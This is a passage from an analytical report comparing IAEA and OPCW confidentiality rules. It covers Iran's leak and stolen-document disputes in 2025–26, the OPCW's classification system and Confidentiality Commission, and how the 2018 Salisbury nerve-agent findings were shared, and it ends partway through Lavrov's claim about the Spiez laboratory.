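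Gharib Abadi named one person, Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director general for safeguards. Iran had complained about him repeatedly, most recently in December 2020, and asked for a prompt investigation, including into whether former officials could still use GovAtom. But in the letter Iran did not identify anything he had disclosed, so it is unclear whether it was accusing him of revealing secrets or objecting to his expert comments on material that was already public.

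Iran's most interesting proposal was a confidentiality commission, like the OPCW's, to monitor how well the IAEA kept secrets, settle disputes and recommend improvements. South Korea had suggested an independent commission in 1996, when the risks were more theoretical. An inquiry by such a body could have helped the IAEA as well as Iran, since it could have cleared an official of an unfounded charge. Without a commission, Iran can repeat an accusation for years without having to prove it.

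The Board later asked for more detail, requesting regular reports in November 2025 on the location, quantity, chemical form and enrichment of Iran's uranium, and on its stock of centrifuges. This request appears in a later IAEA report, the text of which the Iranian news site Tabnak published as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

### The documents that Iran obtained

In November 2024 the Board asked Grossi for a comprehensive assessment of Iran's undeclared nuclear material, including "a full account" of Iran's cooperation, according to the opening paragraphs of the IAEA's report. Grossi issued the confidential report to member states on 31 May 2025. Reuters published its conclusions the same day in *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025).

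In its account of Iran's cooperation, the IAEA made its own complaint about confidentiality, stating that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had acquired highly confidential agency documents. According to Albright and colleagues, these included questions that inspectors intended to ask in upcoming inspections. The IAEA warned that Iran's conduct "may undermine the effective application of safeguards in Iran".

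A state that knows the inspectors' questions in advance can prepare its witnesses, make their accounts agree and move equipment before the inspectors arrive. It can also work out from the questions what the IAEA knows and perhaps who told it. The rules described so far mainly protect the inspected state's secrets, but these risks suggest that inspectors also need to keep some information secret from the state.

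Albright and colleagues note that the IAEA did not explain how Iran got the documents. Hackers may have stolen them, or someone inside the secretariat may have handed them over. A government friendly to Iran seems a less likely source, because the IAEA has little reason to send member states the questions its inspectors plan to ask. The IAEA has also not published the evidence it calls conclusive. Publishing it might reveal how the agency discovered the loss, but until then outsiders have to rely on the agency's word.

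Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna responded to the assessment as a whole in its *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General*. It argued that the absence of any evidence of diversion to military purposes confirmed that Iran's programme was peaceful. This argument does not address the charge about the documents. An online encyclopedia article, *Iran's disclosure of confidential IAEA documents*, mentions a 19-page Iranian reply of 3 June 2025 that objected to defamatory language in connection with the charge. The article is a weak source, and it gives no reason to think that Iran has either admitted acquiring the documents or disproved the charge.

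### The bombing and the charge of helping Iran's enemies

On 12 June 2025 the Board declared Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against the resolution and 11 members abstained. The Iranian government called the resolution politically motivated, according to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*.

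On the same day, Iranian state media began releasing images of documents that Tehran said it had obtained from Israel. The outlets presented the images as proof that Grossi had colluded with the Israelis (Iran International, *Iranian media says alleged document trove points to Israel-IAEA collusion*, 2025). The images deserve the same caution as the archive that Israel took from Iran, because in both cases a party to the conflict chose which documents to show.

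Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. According to the report on Tabnak, the IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi replied that nobody could suspend a safeguards agreement. In Cairo that September, he and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed on inspection procedures, but Iran declared the agreement dead on 20 November, the day the Board adopted its request for more detailed reports.

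The next attack also came just after an IAEA report. On 27 February 2026 Grossi sent governments a confidential report on Iran's refusal of access. The United States had massed forces in the region, and Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* observed that Washington could use the report to argue that Tehran was not being transparent. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the following day. The timing helps to explain why Iranians are suspicious, but citing an IAEA report in public to justify a policy is quite different from receiving secret targeting information from the IAEA.

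Araghchi made a narrower accusation in a 3 April letter to the UN, published by Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). He wrote that Grossi had disclosed sensitive safeguards information in media interviews during March, and that the IAEA might bear legal responsibility if this contributed to further attacks. The interviews are public, so this should be the easiest of Iran's charges to prove, but Araghchi did not say which interview he meant or which fact was confidential.

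Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, went further in November, telling the Russian state broadcaster RT that Grossi had become an enemy who was "relaying information" to Iran's other enemies. *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026), a report by the Cuban state agency Prensa Latina, contains no evidence for the claim, and the IAEA did not immediately respond.

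The strikes are poor evidence that the IAEA helped the attackers, who have their own intelligence services. Albright and colleagues write that Western intelligence discovered Iran's secret enrichment plant at Fordow, and that its public exposure in 2009 forced Iran to place it under safeguards. In November 2026 the IAEA reported that it did "not know" exactly where Iran's newest enrichment plant, at Isfahan, was, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. If that is true, the IAEA could not have revealed the plant's exact position. None of this rules out a leak about older plants, which inspectors had visited for years. But Iran has offered little evidence that an outsider could check, apart from its state media's images.

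### The letters and leaks of November 2026

Iran raised confidentiality again in letters exchanged with Grossi between 3 and 12 November 2026. The IAEA sent member states a document containing the letters, and the Lebanese broadcaster Al Mayadeen published it within hours. Tabnak's *مکاتبات محرمانه ایران و گروسی فاش شد* (2026) gives an Iranian summary.

In its letter of 6 November, Iran said that protecting information about its facilities, nuclear material and staff was vital to national security. It warned that disclosing such information without authorisation, or even commenting on it publicly, could have irreparable consequences. Four days later it drew Grossi's attention to an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and the people connected with it. Iran asked him to prevent the disclosure or misuse of safeguards information and to raise the safety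 of its nuclear scientists with the Board.

The reward makes this concern more concrete, because an inspector or analyst who knows where a scientist works now has information that the United States might pay a large sum for. Grossi answered on 12 November that the IAEA would meet its confidentiality obligations and protect everything it learned through safeguards, and that his reports to the Board would remain factual and objective. According to Tabnak, he announced no new protective measures.

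His next report went to governments on 13 November, and the press had it the same day. The Times of Israel reported in *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* that the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. Two days later Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, blamed American and European pressure for repeated early leaks to Western media. He called the leaks a structural and intentional flaw in the IAEA's management, in a statement carried by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026).

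Baghaei was right that the report had leaked, but Western pressure does not fully explain the leak. Tabnak, which is not a Western outlet, published what it called the text of the same report and said it had received the text exclusively. Al Mayadeen is not Western either. Whoever supplied the two outlets, governments and officials on more than one side of the dispute may see an advantage in early publication.

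### Why inspectors lost access

Iran complained about leaks for twenty years without shutting inspectors out completely. In a 2005 document, it both protested about confidentiality and boasted that it had accepted more than 1,300 person-days of inspection in two years. Poor confidentiality alone therefore cannot explain why access collapsed in 2025.

The IAEA had already lost some access before the bombing. Iran accepted extra monitoring in 2015 under a nuclear deal with the United States and other powers, but the United States announced in 2018 that it was withdrawing. Iran later stopped carrying out its commitments and removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment. As a result, the agency lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuge production and other parts of the programme, according to a summary of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). This gap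 is hard to close because inspectors cannot observe past production.

The attacks best explain why inspectors then lost access. Inspectors had planned to visit the new Isfahan plant on 13 June 2025 but cancelled because the bombing began that day. The IAEA itself then withdrew its staff. In its letters of November 2026, Iran said talks on monitoring could not proceed until the "root causes" had been dealt with, and the cause it described at length was President Trump's threats of further attacks. It raised confidentiality as a serious concern but did not make it the main condition for the inspectors' return.

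Even so, physical danger does not fully explain the lost access. Grossi has also asked for access to facilities that the strikes did not damage. Inspectors still visit Bushehr, although Araghchi listed three strikes on or near its site in March 2026. The reactor there runs on low-enriched Russian fuel, so an inspection reveals little about Iran's own enrichment work. Retaliation probably also plays a part, since Iran ended the Cairo agreement on the same day as a hostile Board resolution. Iran may also have something to hide, but the IAEA's inability to verify the material does not prove that Iran has diverted it.

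Confidentiality has mattered more since the bombing. The IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the war. Inspectors would now have to establish where it is, and an attacker would want the same information. Better secrecy at the IAEA would not end the American threats, but as long as reports leak within hours, Iran has a reasonable argument for refusing to show anyone the material.

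### The case for detailed reports

If the IAEA accepted Iran's demands of 2021, the public and many governments would know much less about the programme. The unit that Iran prefers shows how much they could lose. For uranium enriched to at least 1 per cent, the number of effective kilograms is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment:

- 440 kg at 60 per cent: 440 × 0.6² ≈ 158 effective kilograms
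- 3,960 kg at 20 per cent: 3,960 × 0.2² ≈ 158 effective kilograms

The totals are the same, but the first stock is much closer to the 90 per cent enrichment usually needed for a bomb, and a reader who saw only the total could not tell the two stocks apart.

Small quantities can matter too, and reporting them sometimes helps the accused. In 2005 Iran defended its plutonium research by pointing out that the IAEA put the total amount separated at about 200 milligrams, while other countries produced plutonium by the ton. Two hundred milligrams is 0.0002 effective kilograms, so a report rounded to whole kilograms would have shown zero, and Iran would have lost its best argument that the experiments were minor.

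The May 2025 assessment also shows how detail lets independent readers reach their own conclusions. Albright and colleagues concluded from it that Iran's violations were egregious and that the Board should refer the case to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* agreed that the evidence of past violations was clear, but stressed that the IAEA had found "no credible indications" of a current secret programme of that kind. It warned that a censure resolution could disrupt negotiations. If the IAEA had announced only that Iran was in breach, the Association would have lost an important part of its case for restraint.

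These arguments are strongest for quantities, enrichment levels and the IAEA's reasons for doubting an explanation. They are weaker for the exact location of a state's stored uranium, which the Board also asked for in November 2025. Normally, the IAEA could tell the Board that inspectors had found the declared amount at the declared place without giving the address. But if material had gone missing, members would have good reason to ask where it was last seen, and the answer would be useful to anyone planning an attack.

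## The OPCW's Confidentiality Annex and classification system

The OPCW has detailed confidentiality rules in its treaty and an independent commission for disputes about leaks, both of which some governments wanted the IAEA to have. The rules are in the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex, which binds all 193 members because it is part of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

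Confidentiality needed a whole annex because OPCW inspectors have to visit ordinary commercial plants whose owners are under no suspicion. Many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses, and the inspectors check that nobody diverts them to weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent in some inks and also a raw material for mustard gas.

The OPCW (2017) puts the annex into practice in its much longer Policy on Confidentiality. States open their plants in return for an assurance that inspectors will not look for unrelated information.

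The annex has four parts, covering general principles, the conduct of staff, protection during inspections, and breaches. It requires that a classification system be created and approved by the Conference of the States Parties, but does not contain one itself. A preparatory commission drafted the confidentiality policy and applied it to its own work from 1995, and the Conference adopted it in 1997. The newest version in the OPCW's online document list, *Confidentiality Commission*, dates from November 2017.

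This arrangement largely meets the IAEA secretariat's objection that procedures fixed in a treaty are hard to improve. The Conference can amend the policy, and the director general can rewrite the practical instructions on matters such as locks and computers. The principles are in the treaty, so a director general who finds them inconvenient cannot drop them.

### Inside the plant

Like the IAEA, the OPCW may ask only for the minimum information it needs. The annex also requires it to specify as precisely as possible what a state must provide, which makes it harder for inspectors to widen their requests once on site.

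The inspected state may identify equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. It may take whatever measures it thinks necessary to protect them, as long as it still demonstrates compliance. For individual plants, the OPCW and the state negotiate facility agreements, which set out where inspectors may go, which records they may read, how they take samples and where confidential papers are kept. Photographs and plans that inspectors need only at that plant may be locked up there.

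Inspectors will sometimes learn things that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. They may not write such things down or discuss them, even within the team. The policy applies the same principle to physical traces, because dust on a sleeve or a filter could reveal what a plant makes. Depending on the site, inspectors may have to:

- change their clothes before or after entering an area;
- leave personal belongings outside;
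- clean their equipment more thoroughly than usual;
- send equipment to the secretariat under joint seal, for decontamination while a representative of the state watches;
- leave removable parts behind or, if nothing else works, the whole instrument.

Inspectors must also give the state a copy of the material they take away. If the state has not received a copy of information it considers confidential, inspectors may not take that information off the site without its consent. The state therefore has a record of what the OPCW took, which would be useful if it later suspected a leak.

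A guilty state could use these rules to hide evidence if it alone decided what was relevant. Under the policy, the inspectors make the final decision, at least for their preliminary findings. After full consultation, a state cannot object if they include information they still consider relevant to compliance. The IAEA's comparable authority is less explicit.

A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection and, if the inspected state agrees, send an observer. This creates an additional risk that a rival government's representative will see confidential material. The policy makes the accusing state responsible for what its observer does with the information. That state must also have effective penalties ready, comparable to those for its own officials, but the inspected state has to trust it to enforce them.

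### Three levels of classification

The policy sorts confidential information by how much damage its disclosure could do to the treaty, a state, a company or an individual.

| Level | Effect of disclosure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Would be prejudicial | Routine confidential letters between a government and the secretariat |
| OPCW Protected | May cause substantial damage | Unpublished technical information about a production process |
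| OPCW Highly Protected | Would cause serious damage | A detailed list of a plant's customers and the quantities sold to each |

These are only examples. A state can give its annual declaration about its chemical industry any of the three levels. It is supposed to consider the criteria, but the policy leaves the decision to the state. If a document looks confidential but arrives without a marking, the director general applies a provisional level and asks the government to confirm or change it. Unmarked sensitive information that inspectors learn on site gets the highest level until the state decides otherwise.

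Once a state has supplied information, nobody may lower or remove its classification without the state's written consent. The classification lasts indefinitely unless the state sets an end date. A report that draws on several documents normally takes at least the classification level of the most sensitive one.

These rules encourage overclassification, because a cautious official risks little by choosing a high level and the secretariat can ask for a lower one but cannot impose it. The policy partly remedies this by letting staff mark paragraphs separately or put sensitive material in a confidential annex, so that they can later share the rest more widely.

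Even unclassified documents need separate approval from the OPCW before they can be made public. In 2024 the secretariat began marking all unclassified documents "OPCW Official", as Odette Melono, the deputy director general, told the Confidentiality Commission that May (Melono (2024), in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*). The procedures for the three confidential levels did not change.

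### What every member receives

A state can choose how strictly others must guard its declaration, but it cannot keep the declaration from them. The annex requires the secretariat to give all members, as a matter of routine, the data they need to be assured that the others are complying. This includes:

- each state's initial and annual declarations, covering matters such as chemical weapons, old production sites and relevant industry;
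- general reports on the results and effectiveness of verification;
- anything else that the treaty requires the OPCW to supply to all members.

The rule works because a document's classification level determines only how people must store, copy and send it. The need-to-know rule determines who may read it, and the policy treats every member state as having an "unquestionable need to know" the data on this list. A Highly Protected declaration therefore goes to the same governments as a Restricted one, but with more precautions. The policy adds that a state may not use classification to conceal a violation.

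A small country with no seat on the OPCW's Executive Council can still read what its neighbour has declared and compare it with trade records or its own intelligence. IAEA members outside the Board have no equivalent right.

But the routine list covers mainly what states say about themselves and leaves out the plant diagrams, sample results and photographs that inspectors use to check a declaration. Inspection reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance, and if necessary the secretariat must put them into a less sensitive form before other governments see them. If a member needs more for a particular purpose, such as clearing up a suspicion, the director general or a designated senior official must confirm the need, and the state that supplied the information or that it concerns must normally agree. In routine verification, most members therefore see the declaration but have to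 trust the secretariat's check of it. Members can receive more in politically important cases. After the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, for example, all members received a classified report and the public received a summary.

Wide distribution also leaves many copies outside the secretariat's control. For the two higher levels, the secretariat records how many copies it makes for governments and who receives them. Each government must protect the information at least as well as it protects comparable national secrets. On request, it must explain how it handles the information and name the people who have received it. These rules seem to offer more help than the IAEA's in tracing a leak from a member state, but the government under suspicion would supply the list of names.

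### Who in the secretariat may look

Each job description in the secretariat specifies what confidential information the post requires, and rank alone does not give anyone access. For Highly Protected material, a staff member also needs written authorisation for the particular case. Staff may copy such material only with the recorded consent of a senior colleague or under a standing order, and each copy has a number. Computer systems record who opens confidential files, and the secretariat regularly audits the records.

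OPCW staff replace the name of a plant with a code where possible. This resembles the IAEA's practice of sending anonymous samples to its laboratories, but applies to stored information generally. Someone who steals a coded file may learn how a product is made without knowing which company makes it. The method will sometimes fail, because a specialist could recognise an unusual process from the description.

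The state also learns in advance who will see its information. For example, the secretariat must notify Brazil at least 30 days before giving an analyst access to Brazil's confidential declarations. For inspectors, the OPCW's notice that it proposes to appoint them serves the same purpose.

Brazil can use the month's notice to check the analyst's background, ask why the access is necessary or raise a conflict of interest, such as recent work for a competitor of a Brazilian company. Neither the annex nor the policy lets it veto the analyst's clearance. This seems sensible, because a state with something to hide could use a veto to reject one capable analyst after another. In an emergency, the secretariat may need a specialist immediately. It can avoid the month's delay only by clearing enough people beforehand, which means giving more people access than routine work requires.

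Laboratories and experts outside the secretariat must sign secrecy agreements before they receive confidential information, and the secretariat must inform the state concerned. Staff sign individual agreements that last for their employment and the five years after it. The annex also forbids them to disclose confidential information after they leave, and it sets no end date. An inspector in the sixth year of retirement therefore still has a duty of secrecy, but the personal contract that could support a legal case has expired.

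Governments may submit information on paper or electronically. Either way, the policy requires the secretariat's procedures to ensure that the item reaches its intended destination, that only authorised users can read it, and that the recipient can verify the sender. The last requirement protects against forgery, which matters because a false declaration sent in a state's name could set off an investigation. The policy leaves the choice of technology to the director general's directives. This is probably wise because the policy itself can become outdated, and it still lists fax as a method of communication.

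### Release outside the OPCW

In the policy, "release" means giving information to anyone outside the OPCW and the relevant authorities in member states, such as a journalist, a university or the United Nations. Sharing a declaration with the 193 member governments therefore does not count as a release.

The director general may publish general information about the treaty's implementation and facts about the organisation, provided they are not confidential. Unclassified information about a particular state may also be released if that state requests or agrees to it. Requests to release anything else go to the Executive Council or the Conference.

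The OPCW must sometimes give confidential information to another body without making it public. For example, if the Council takes a case of cheating to the UN Security Council, diplomats there will want evidence. Before the OPCW shares the information, the director general must confirm that the recipient can protect it. The OPCW can also limit how the recipient uses the information, such as by requiring its return after a fixed period or by showing it on a screen during a meeting without handing out copies. These limits reduce the number of documents that can leak later, but they do not stop anyone from taking notes.

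The rules are less clear about what happens when the accused state objects to the release. If the state agrees, no further consultation is necessary. Otherwise the Council or the Conference must decide. But the director general must also obtain the state's written consent when preparing the proposal, and the policy's only limit on refusal is that a state may not withhold consent to avoid its treaty obligations. This suggests that a guilty state should not be able to block the evidence against it. But the policy does not specify who decides whether a refusal is improper, and a determined state could argue about it for a long time.

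### What happens after a leak

Suppose a company that makes thiodiglycol discovers that a competitor has its process diagram, which OPCW inspectors had recently studied. The competitor might have got it from an inspector, a former employee of the company or a government official. The OPCW's confidentiality policy sets out how to investigate such cases.

A company that suspects a leak has to persuade its government to make an allegation, because the company's own complaint does not oblige the OPCW's director general to investigate. The government should write to the director general and, if it can, state what leaked, when and where it happened, and what damage it expects. Even without an allegation, the director general must investigate if there are facts that would justify a reasonable belief that someone has broken the rules.

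The director general is personally responsible for investigating an alleged violation but may assign the work to a senior official. The first task is to decide whether there is a *prima facie* case, meaning enough evidence that, if true, a reasonable person could conclude that a violation had occurred. If there isn't, the director general may close the investigation. If there is, and the case affects a state's interests, the director general must notify the Executive Council that an investigation is under way.

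Investigators looking into a suspected breach can interview staff, examine records and ask governments how they handled their copies, but they may not use coercion. During the investigation, the director general can remove a suspect's access, stop their pay or, in a serious case, suspend them. If the investigation takes more than three months, the complaining state should receive a progress report.

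The director general writes two versions of the investigation report. The full one goes to those directly involved, including the complaining state and any accused employee. Other members can request a version without the confidential details, and a summary appears in the director general's annual report to the Conference. The investigation report must assess how serious any breach was, considering whether it was deliberate, what damage it did and whether anyone profited. If investigators find no breach, the report should clear the accused by name. Under such a rule, Iran's complaint about Olli Heinonen would have had to end in either a finding of a breach or an exoneration, unless the director general had closed it for lack of evidence.

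Any unauthorised disclosure of OPCW information is a breach, whatever the motive and even if it causes no harm. Staff can also violate their obligations without disclosing anything, if they ignore the handling rules and create a clear risk of a leak. An inspector who left the company's diagram unattended in a hotel lobby could be punished even if nobody read it. The policy makes no exception for staff who disclose information because they believe the OPCW is suppressing it, which became important in the Douma leaks.

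### Punishing the person or state responsible

Serving staff face discipline under the OPCW's staff rules and can appeal. With former staff, the director general can only censure them in writing, bar them from future employment at the OPCW, and withdraw financial entitlements such as those from its provident fund. These penalties would not worry someone who had sold a valuable process for a large sum and did not want to return.

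Criminal prosecution would be a stronger deterrent, but international officials normally have legal immunity for what they do in their work. The director general may waive it for a serious breach, once the investigation has established who was responsible and that the breach caused damage. A member state must then bring the case. Under the policy, states are to take measures that make prosecution possible, but it does not prescribe a criminal offence or settle which country should prosecute. If the inspector lives in a country whose law does not cover the leak, the waiver may not lead to a prosecution. Germany's unsuccessful proposal on national secrecy laws was meant to address the same problem at the IAEA.

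If the evidence points to a government, the OPCW has even less power. The government must help the director general, explain how it protected the information and take appropriate legal action. The director general can also refer the matter to the Executive Council. But a government that leaked the diagram on purpose is unlikely to prosecute the official who followed its instructions.

The procedure also creates a potential conflict of interest, because the director general runs the secretariat, investigates its employees and decides whether to lift their immunity. A finding that the secretariat was careless would reflect badly on the director general. An internal oversight office audits the confidentiality system separately, but it is also part of the secretariat. A state that does not trust the result therefore needs recourse outside the secretariat.

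### The Confidentiality Commission

The main purpose of the Confidentiality Commission is to settle disputes over breaches of confidentiality. A state that has complained of a breach and is dissatisfied with the director general's report can ask the Commission to take up the case, but it must first try to settle the matter through consultation. The director general can also refer a stalled investigation to the Commission.

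The Commission has 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's five regional groups. Governments nominate them and the Conference appoints them for two years, but they serve in a personal capacity and may not hold another post in the organisation. Their backgrounds include law, the chemical industry, and military and data security. According to the OPCW, members can serve up to three terms in a row, and those for 2023–25 included nationals of Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Britain. This mix makes it hard for one bloc to control the result, especially since a decision without consensus needs the votes of two thirds of all members. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, a separate institution, provides the registry, so the Commission does not depend on the secretariat to administer a case against the secretariat itself.

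The OPCW's Confidentiality Commission can hear disputes between a state and the OPCW over a breach, disputes that the Conference of the States Parties refers to it, and disputes that two states agree to bring. A company whose confidential information was disclosed cannot bring a case itself.

The Commission tries mediation first. Under the procedures reproduced in the OPCW's *Amendments to the Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2022), its chair must offer mediation within 21 days after the accused side delivers its statement of defence. If the parties cannot agree, the Commission can establish the facts or attempt conciliation, and then has 30 days to issue a final report. The report must state whether a breach occurred, who was responsible and how much damage it caused. It also recommends a remedy and sets a deadline for the parties to accept or reject it.

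The parties to a dispute can reject the Confidentiality Commission's findings because its reports are not binding. The OPCW's confidentiality policy provides for binding arbitration only between two states that have both agreed to it. A state in dispute with the OPCW can therefore get an independent opinion that the secretariat leaked its information, but not an order that the organisation must obey. The Commission can refer the matter to the Conference of the States Parties, where the other members would decide what to do.

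There is no clear public evidence that the Commission has ever decided a real dispute. In her 2024 speech, Melono spoke of its readiness "if called upon" and mentioned no past case. The OPCW's online list of Commission documents contains no rulings either, though the list is incomplete and the Commission could have settled a case confidentially. At the time of the speech, its members were about to practise conciliation and arbitration on an invented case. The OPCW has long paid for such training. A 1997 decision, *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission*, provided for up to three days' training a year in dispute resolution from 1998.

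If the Commission has had no cases, that may be because serious breaches are rare, because governments settle them quietly with the director general, or because they see little point in a long procedure that ends in a recommendation. The Commission could still be useful without cases, because the possibility of an outside review gives the director general a reason to investigate properly. But its record does not show how it would perform if, say, Russia accused the secretariat of leaking to Britain and the Commission's members included a national of each country.

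### Who pays for the damage

The company could not expect compensation from the OPCW, even if the Commission found that an inspector had sold the thiodiglycol process and estimated the company's loss. Under the annex, the organisation "shall not be held liable" for a breach of confidentiality by members of its secretariat.

This is hard on the company, which had no part in hiring or supervising the inspector and had to let them in because its government had joined the treaty. The company could try to sue the inspector if the director general waived the inspector's immunity and a court accepted the case, but few inspectors could pay for the loss of a valuable industrial process. The clause also removes a financial reason for the OPCW to spend money on security. The IAEA's secretariat, by contrast, acknowledged that a state could hold the agency responsible.

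Still, there are reasonable arguments for the clause. Member states fund the OPCW, so a large award would come from their taxpayers or from the inspection budget. It would also be hard to prove how a secret leaked when the company, its government and the secretariat had all held copies. And if the secretariat faced large claims, it might protect itself by collecting less evidence than it needed.

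These arguments justify a limit on liability more than a complete exemption. Members could have set a maximum payment, or created a small fund for companies that could prove their loss. The policy does mention that individual states might provide compensation, and it allows them to develop such measures in agreements with the OPCW. A government could therefore promise to compensate its own companies for leaks by inspectors. The companies would then have less reason to resist inspections, and the government that had agreed to let the inspectors in would bear the cost.

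## Salisbury 2018: a classified report for all members and a public summary

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, his daughter Yulia and a police officer, Nick Bailey, in Salisbury, England. Skripal was a former Russian military intelligence officer whom Russia had convicted of spying for Britain and later released in a prisoner swap. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Britain says the Soviet Union developed. The British government blamed the Russian state, which denied involvement.

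Britain asked the OPCW to identify the chemical independently. The secretariat put the chemical's name and structure in a classified report for all member governments and left them out of a two-page public summary.

### The British request

Britain asked for technical help rather than a challenge inspection of Russia. It used Article VIII, paragraph 38(e) of the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the secretariat gives members such help, including the evaluation of chemicals. According to the OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at Its Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (2018), the task was to identify the substance from samples that the organisation's own experts had collected.

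This route gave Britain control over who saw the result. The director general, Ahmet Üzümcü, told the Council on 4 April that he would send the report to London and that other states could read it only if Britain agreed. The OPCW handled all such visits this way. A government that disliked the finding could therefore have kept it from the other members, who have an automatic right to information from declarations but not to reports of this kind. Britain had said a week before the laboratory results arrived that it preferred to share the report, which was more convincing than a promise made after reading them.

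Russia's ambassador, Shulgin (2018), disputed the legal basis in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*, calling independent verification of British findings an invention that appeared nowhere in the treaty. The objection is weak where it concerns the chemistry, because paragraph 38(e) explicitly mentions the evaluation of chemicals. It is slightly stronger against the summary's wording, which presented the result as confirming what Britain had found. Üzümcü insisted that his team had taken no part in the British investigation.

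### Samples and laboratories

The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) describes what the organisation's experts did in Britain from 21 to 23 March. They collected samples at places that might still be contaminated and took blood from the three patients, whose identity they checked against official photographs. They kept a full chain of custody, a record of who held each sample at every stage. They also obtained portions of the samples British officials had taken earlier, to check the British analysis.

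At the OPCW's laboratory, staff divided the samples in front of a British expert and gave Britain a portion of each. Britain could then repeat the tests and challenge a result it thought wrong. Üzümcü mentioned no portion for any other government, so Russia could not check the results this way.

The OPCW sent the rest to designated laboratories, which are national institutes that it has approved for this work and tests regularly. Swissinfo's *Spiez Laboratory aces chemical weapons test* describes a two-week test in which 19 institutes had to identify every chemical relevant to the treaty in their samples. For Salisbury, two laboratories analysed the environmental samples and two others analysed the blood. Britain's ambassador, Wilson (2018), says in *OPCW Executive Council meeting* that all four detected the nerve agent.

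The secretariat does not tell member states which laboratories it has chosen. A government that knew could put pressure on the scientists or try to discredit them in advance. Switzerland's deputy representative told the Council that the confidentiality agreements with laboratories exist to ensure impartial analysis (Olivieri Lozano, 2018, *Statement by Nadine Olivieri Lozano*).

The laboratories also received a control sample that the OPCW had prepared. If a laboratory misses the chemical in a control, the OPCW has reason to doubt that laboratory's other results. The check works only if the laboratory does not know what the control contains. Agreement between two laboratories is also better evidence if they have not discussed their results. Üzümcü did not explain publicly how the OPCW labelled the samples or whether the laboratories knew of one another.

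### What each reader could check

| Material | Who received it | What it let them check |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Anyone | The dates and steps of the work, and whether the result agreed with Britain's |
| Classified report | All member governments | The chemical's name and structure, and the detailed custody record |
| Laboratories' full reports | The secretariat | The measurements behind the identification |

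The summary has twelve short paragraphs. It confirms the British finding about the chemical's identity but does not state what that finding was or use the word "Novichok". Members of the public therefore had to assume that Britain had told the OPCW what it had told the press.

Governments could check this by looking up the chemical's name in the classified report. Wilson said they had received the same unredacted text as Britain. Russia, the accused state, could also read it, and would have had every reason to object publicly if the report had named a different chemical from the one Britain announced. This gave some protection to members of the public, who could not read the report themselves.

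The secretariat was supposed to keep the full laboratory reports to itself. Shulgin objected that specialists needed the spectral analysis to reach a final conclusion, and said the secretariat had given this material only to London. But Üzümcü said in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018) that the secretariat did not share full laboratory reports with member states, to protect the laboratories' identities. Whoever is right, Britain had more information than other members because it had its own analysis and a portion of each sample.

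Shulgin had a point, because a chemist cannot verify an identification from a name and a drawing. The OPCW could have removed the laboratories' names from the data, although the equipment and methods might still have identified them. But the data would probably not have satisfied Russia, since Shulgin also demanded access to the victims and to all the information Britain held.

The OPCW again produced a classified report and a public summary later that year. In late June, Charlie Rowley and Dawn Sturgess found a discarded perfume bottle in nearby Amesbury. Sturgess sprayed the contents on her wrists and died nine days later (Costanzi and Koblentz 2020, *Updating the CWC*). The OPCW's *Salisbury incident* reports that two designated laboratories found the same chemical as in March. Britain again asked the OPCW to send the full report to all members and release a summary to the public.

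### Who was responsible

The OPCW did not say who had carried out the attack, and Britain had not asked it to. Wilson acknowledged that neither the OPCW's report nor the British laboratory's analysis identified the country or laboratory that had made the agent. Britain blamed Russia on other grounds, arguing that only Russia had the technical means, the operational experience and the motive. Part of that case came from intelligence that other governments could not examine.

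The summary notes that the chemical was very pure. Some governments inferred more from this than the OPCW had, though they may have been right. Wilson thought the purity pointed to a highly sophisticated laboratory, and Canada's ambassador thought it pointed to one run by a state (Nölke, 2018, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Sabine Nölke*).

Shulgin replied that the report contained no "Russian footprint", that several Western countries had worked on such agents, and that British special services had staged a provocation. He was right about the report. But even if several Western countries had worked on such agents, that would not show that British services had staged a provocation.

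Because the OPCW identified the chemical but did not say who was responsible, governments could accept its finding without accepting Britain's accusation against Russia. Switzerland did so. Olivieri Lozano treated the identification as confirmed and said Russia had questions to answer, but she wanted to wait for the criminal investigation before concluding who was behind the attack.

### The claim about a second chemical

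On 14 April, two days after the summary came out, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that the laboratory in Spiez, Switzerland, had also found traces in the samples of a second chemical and of its precursor, a substance from which the chemical can be made. He cited information that he said had come from the laboratory in confidence. He said that NATO countries had possessed this chemical and that Russia never had. TASS's *Russia asks OPCW why Swiss experts' conclusions on Salisbury case omitted* reported that he asked the OPCW why it had left out the Spiez findings.

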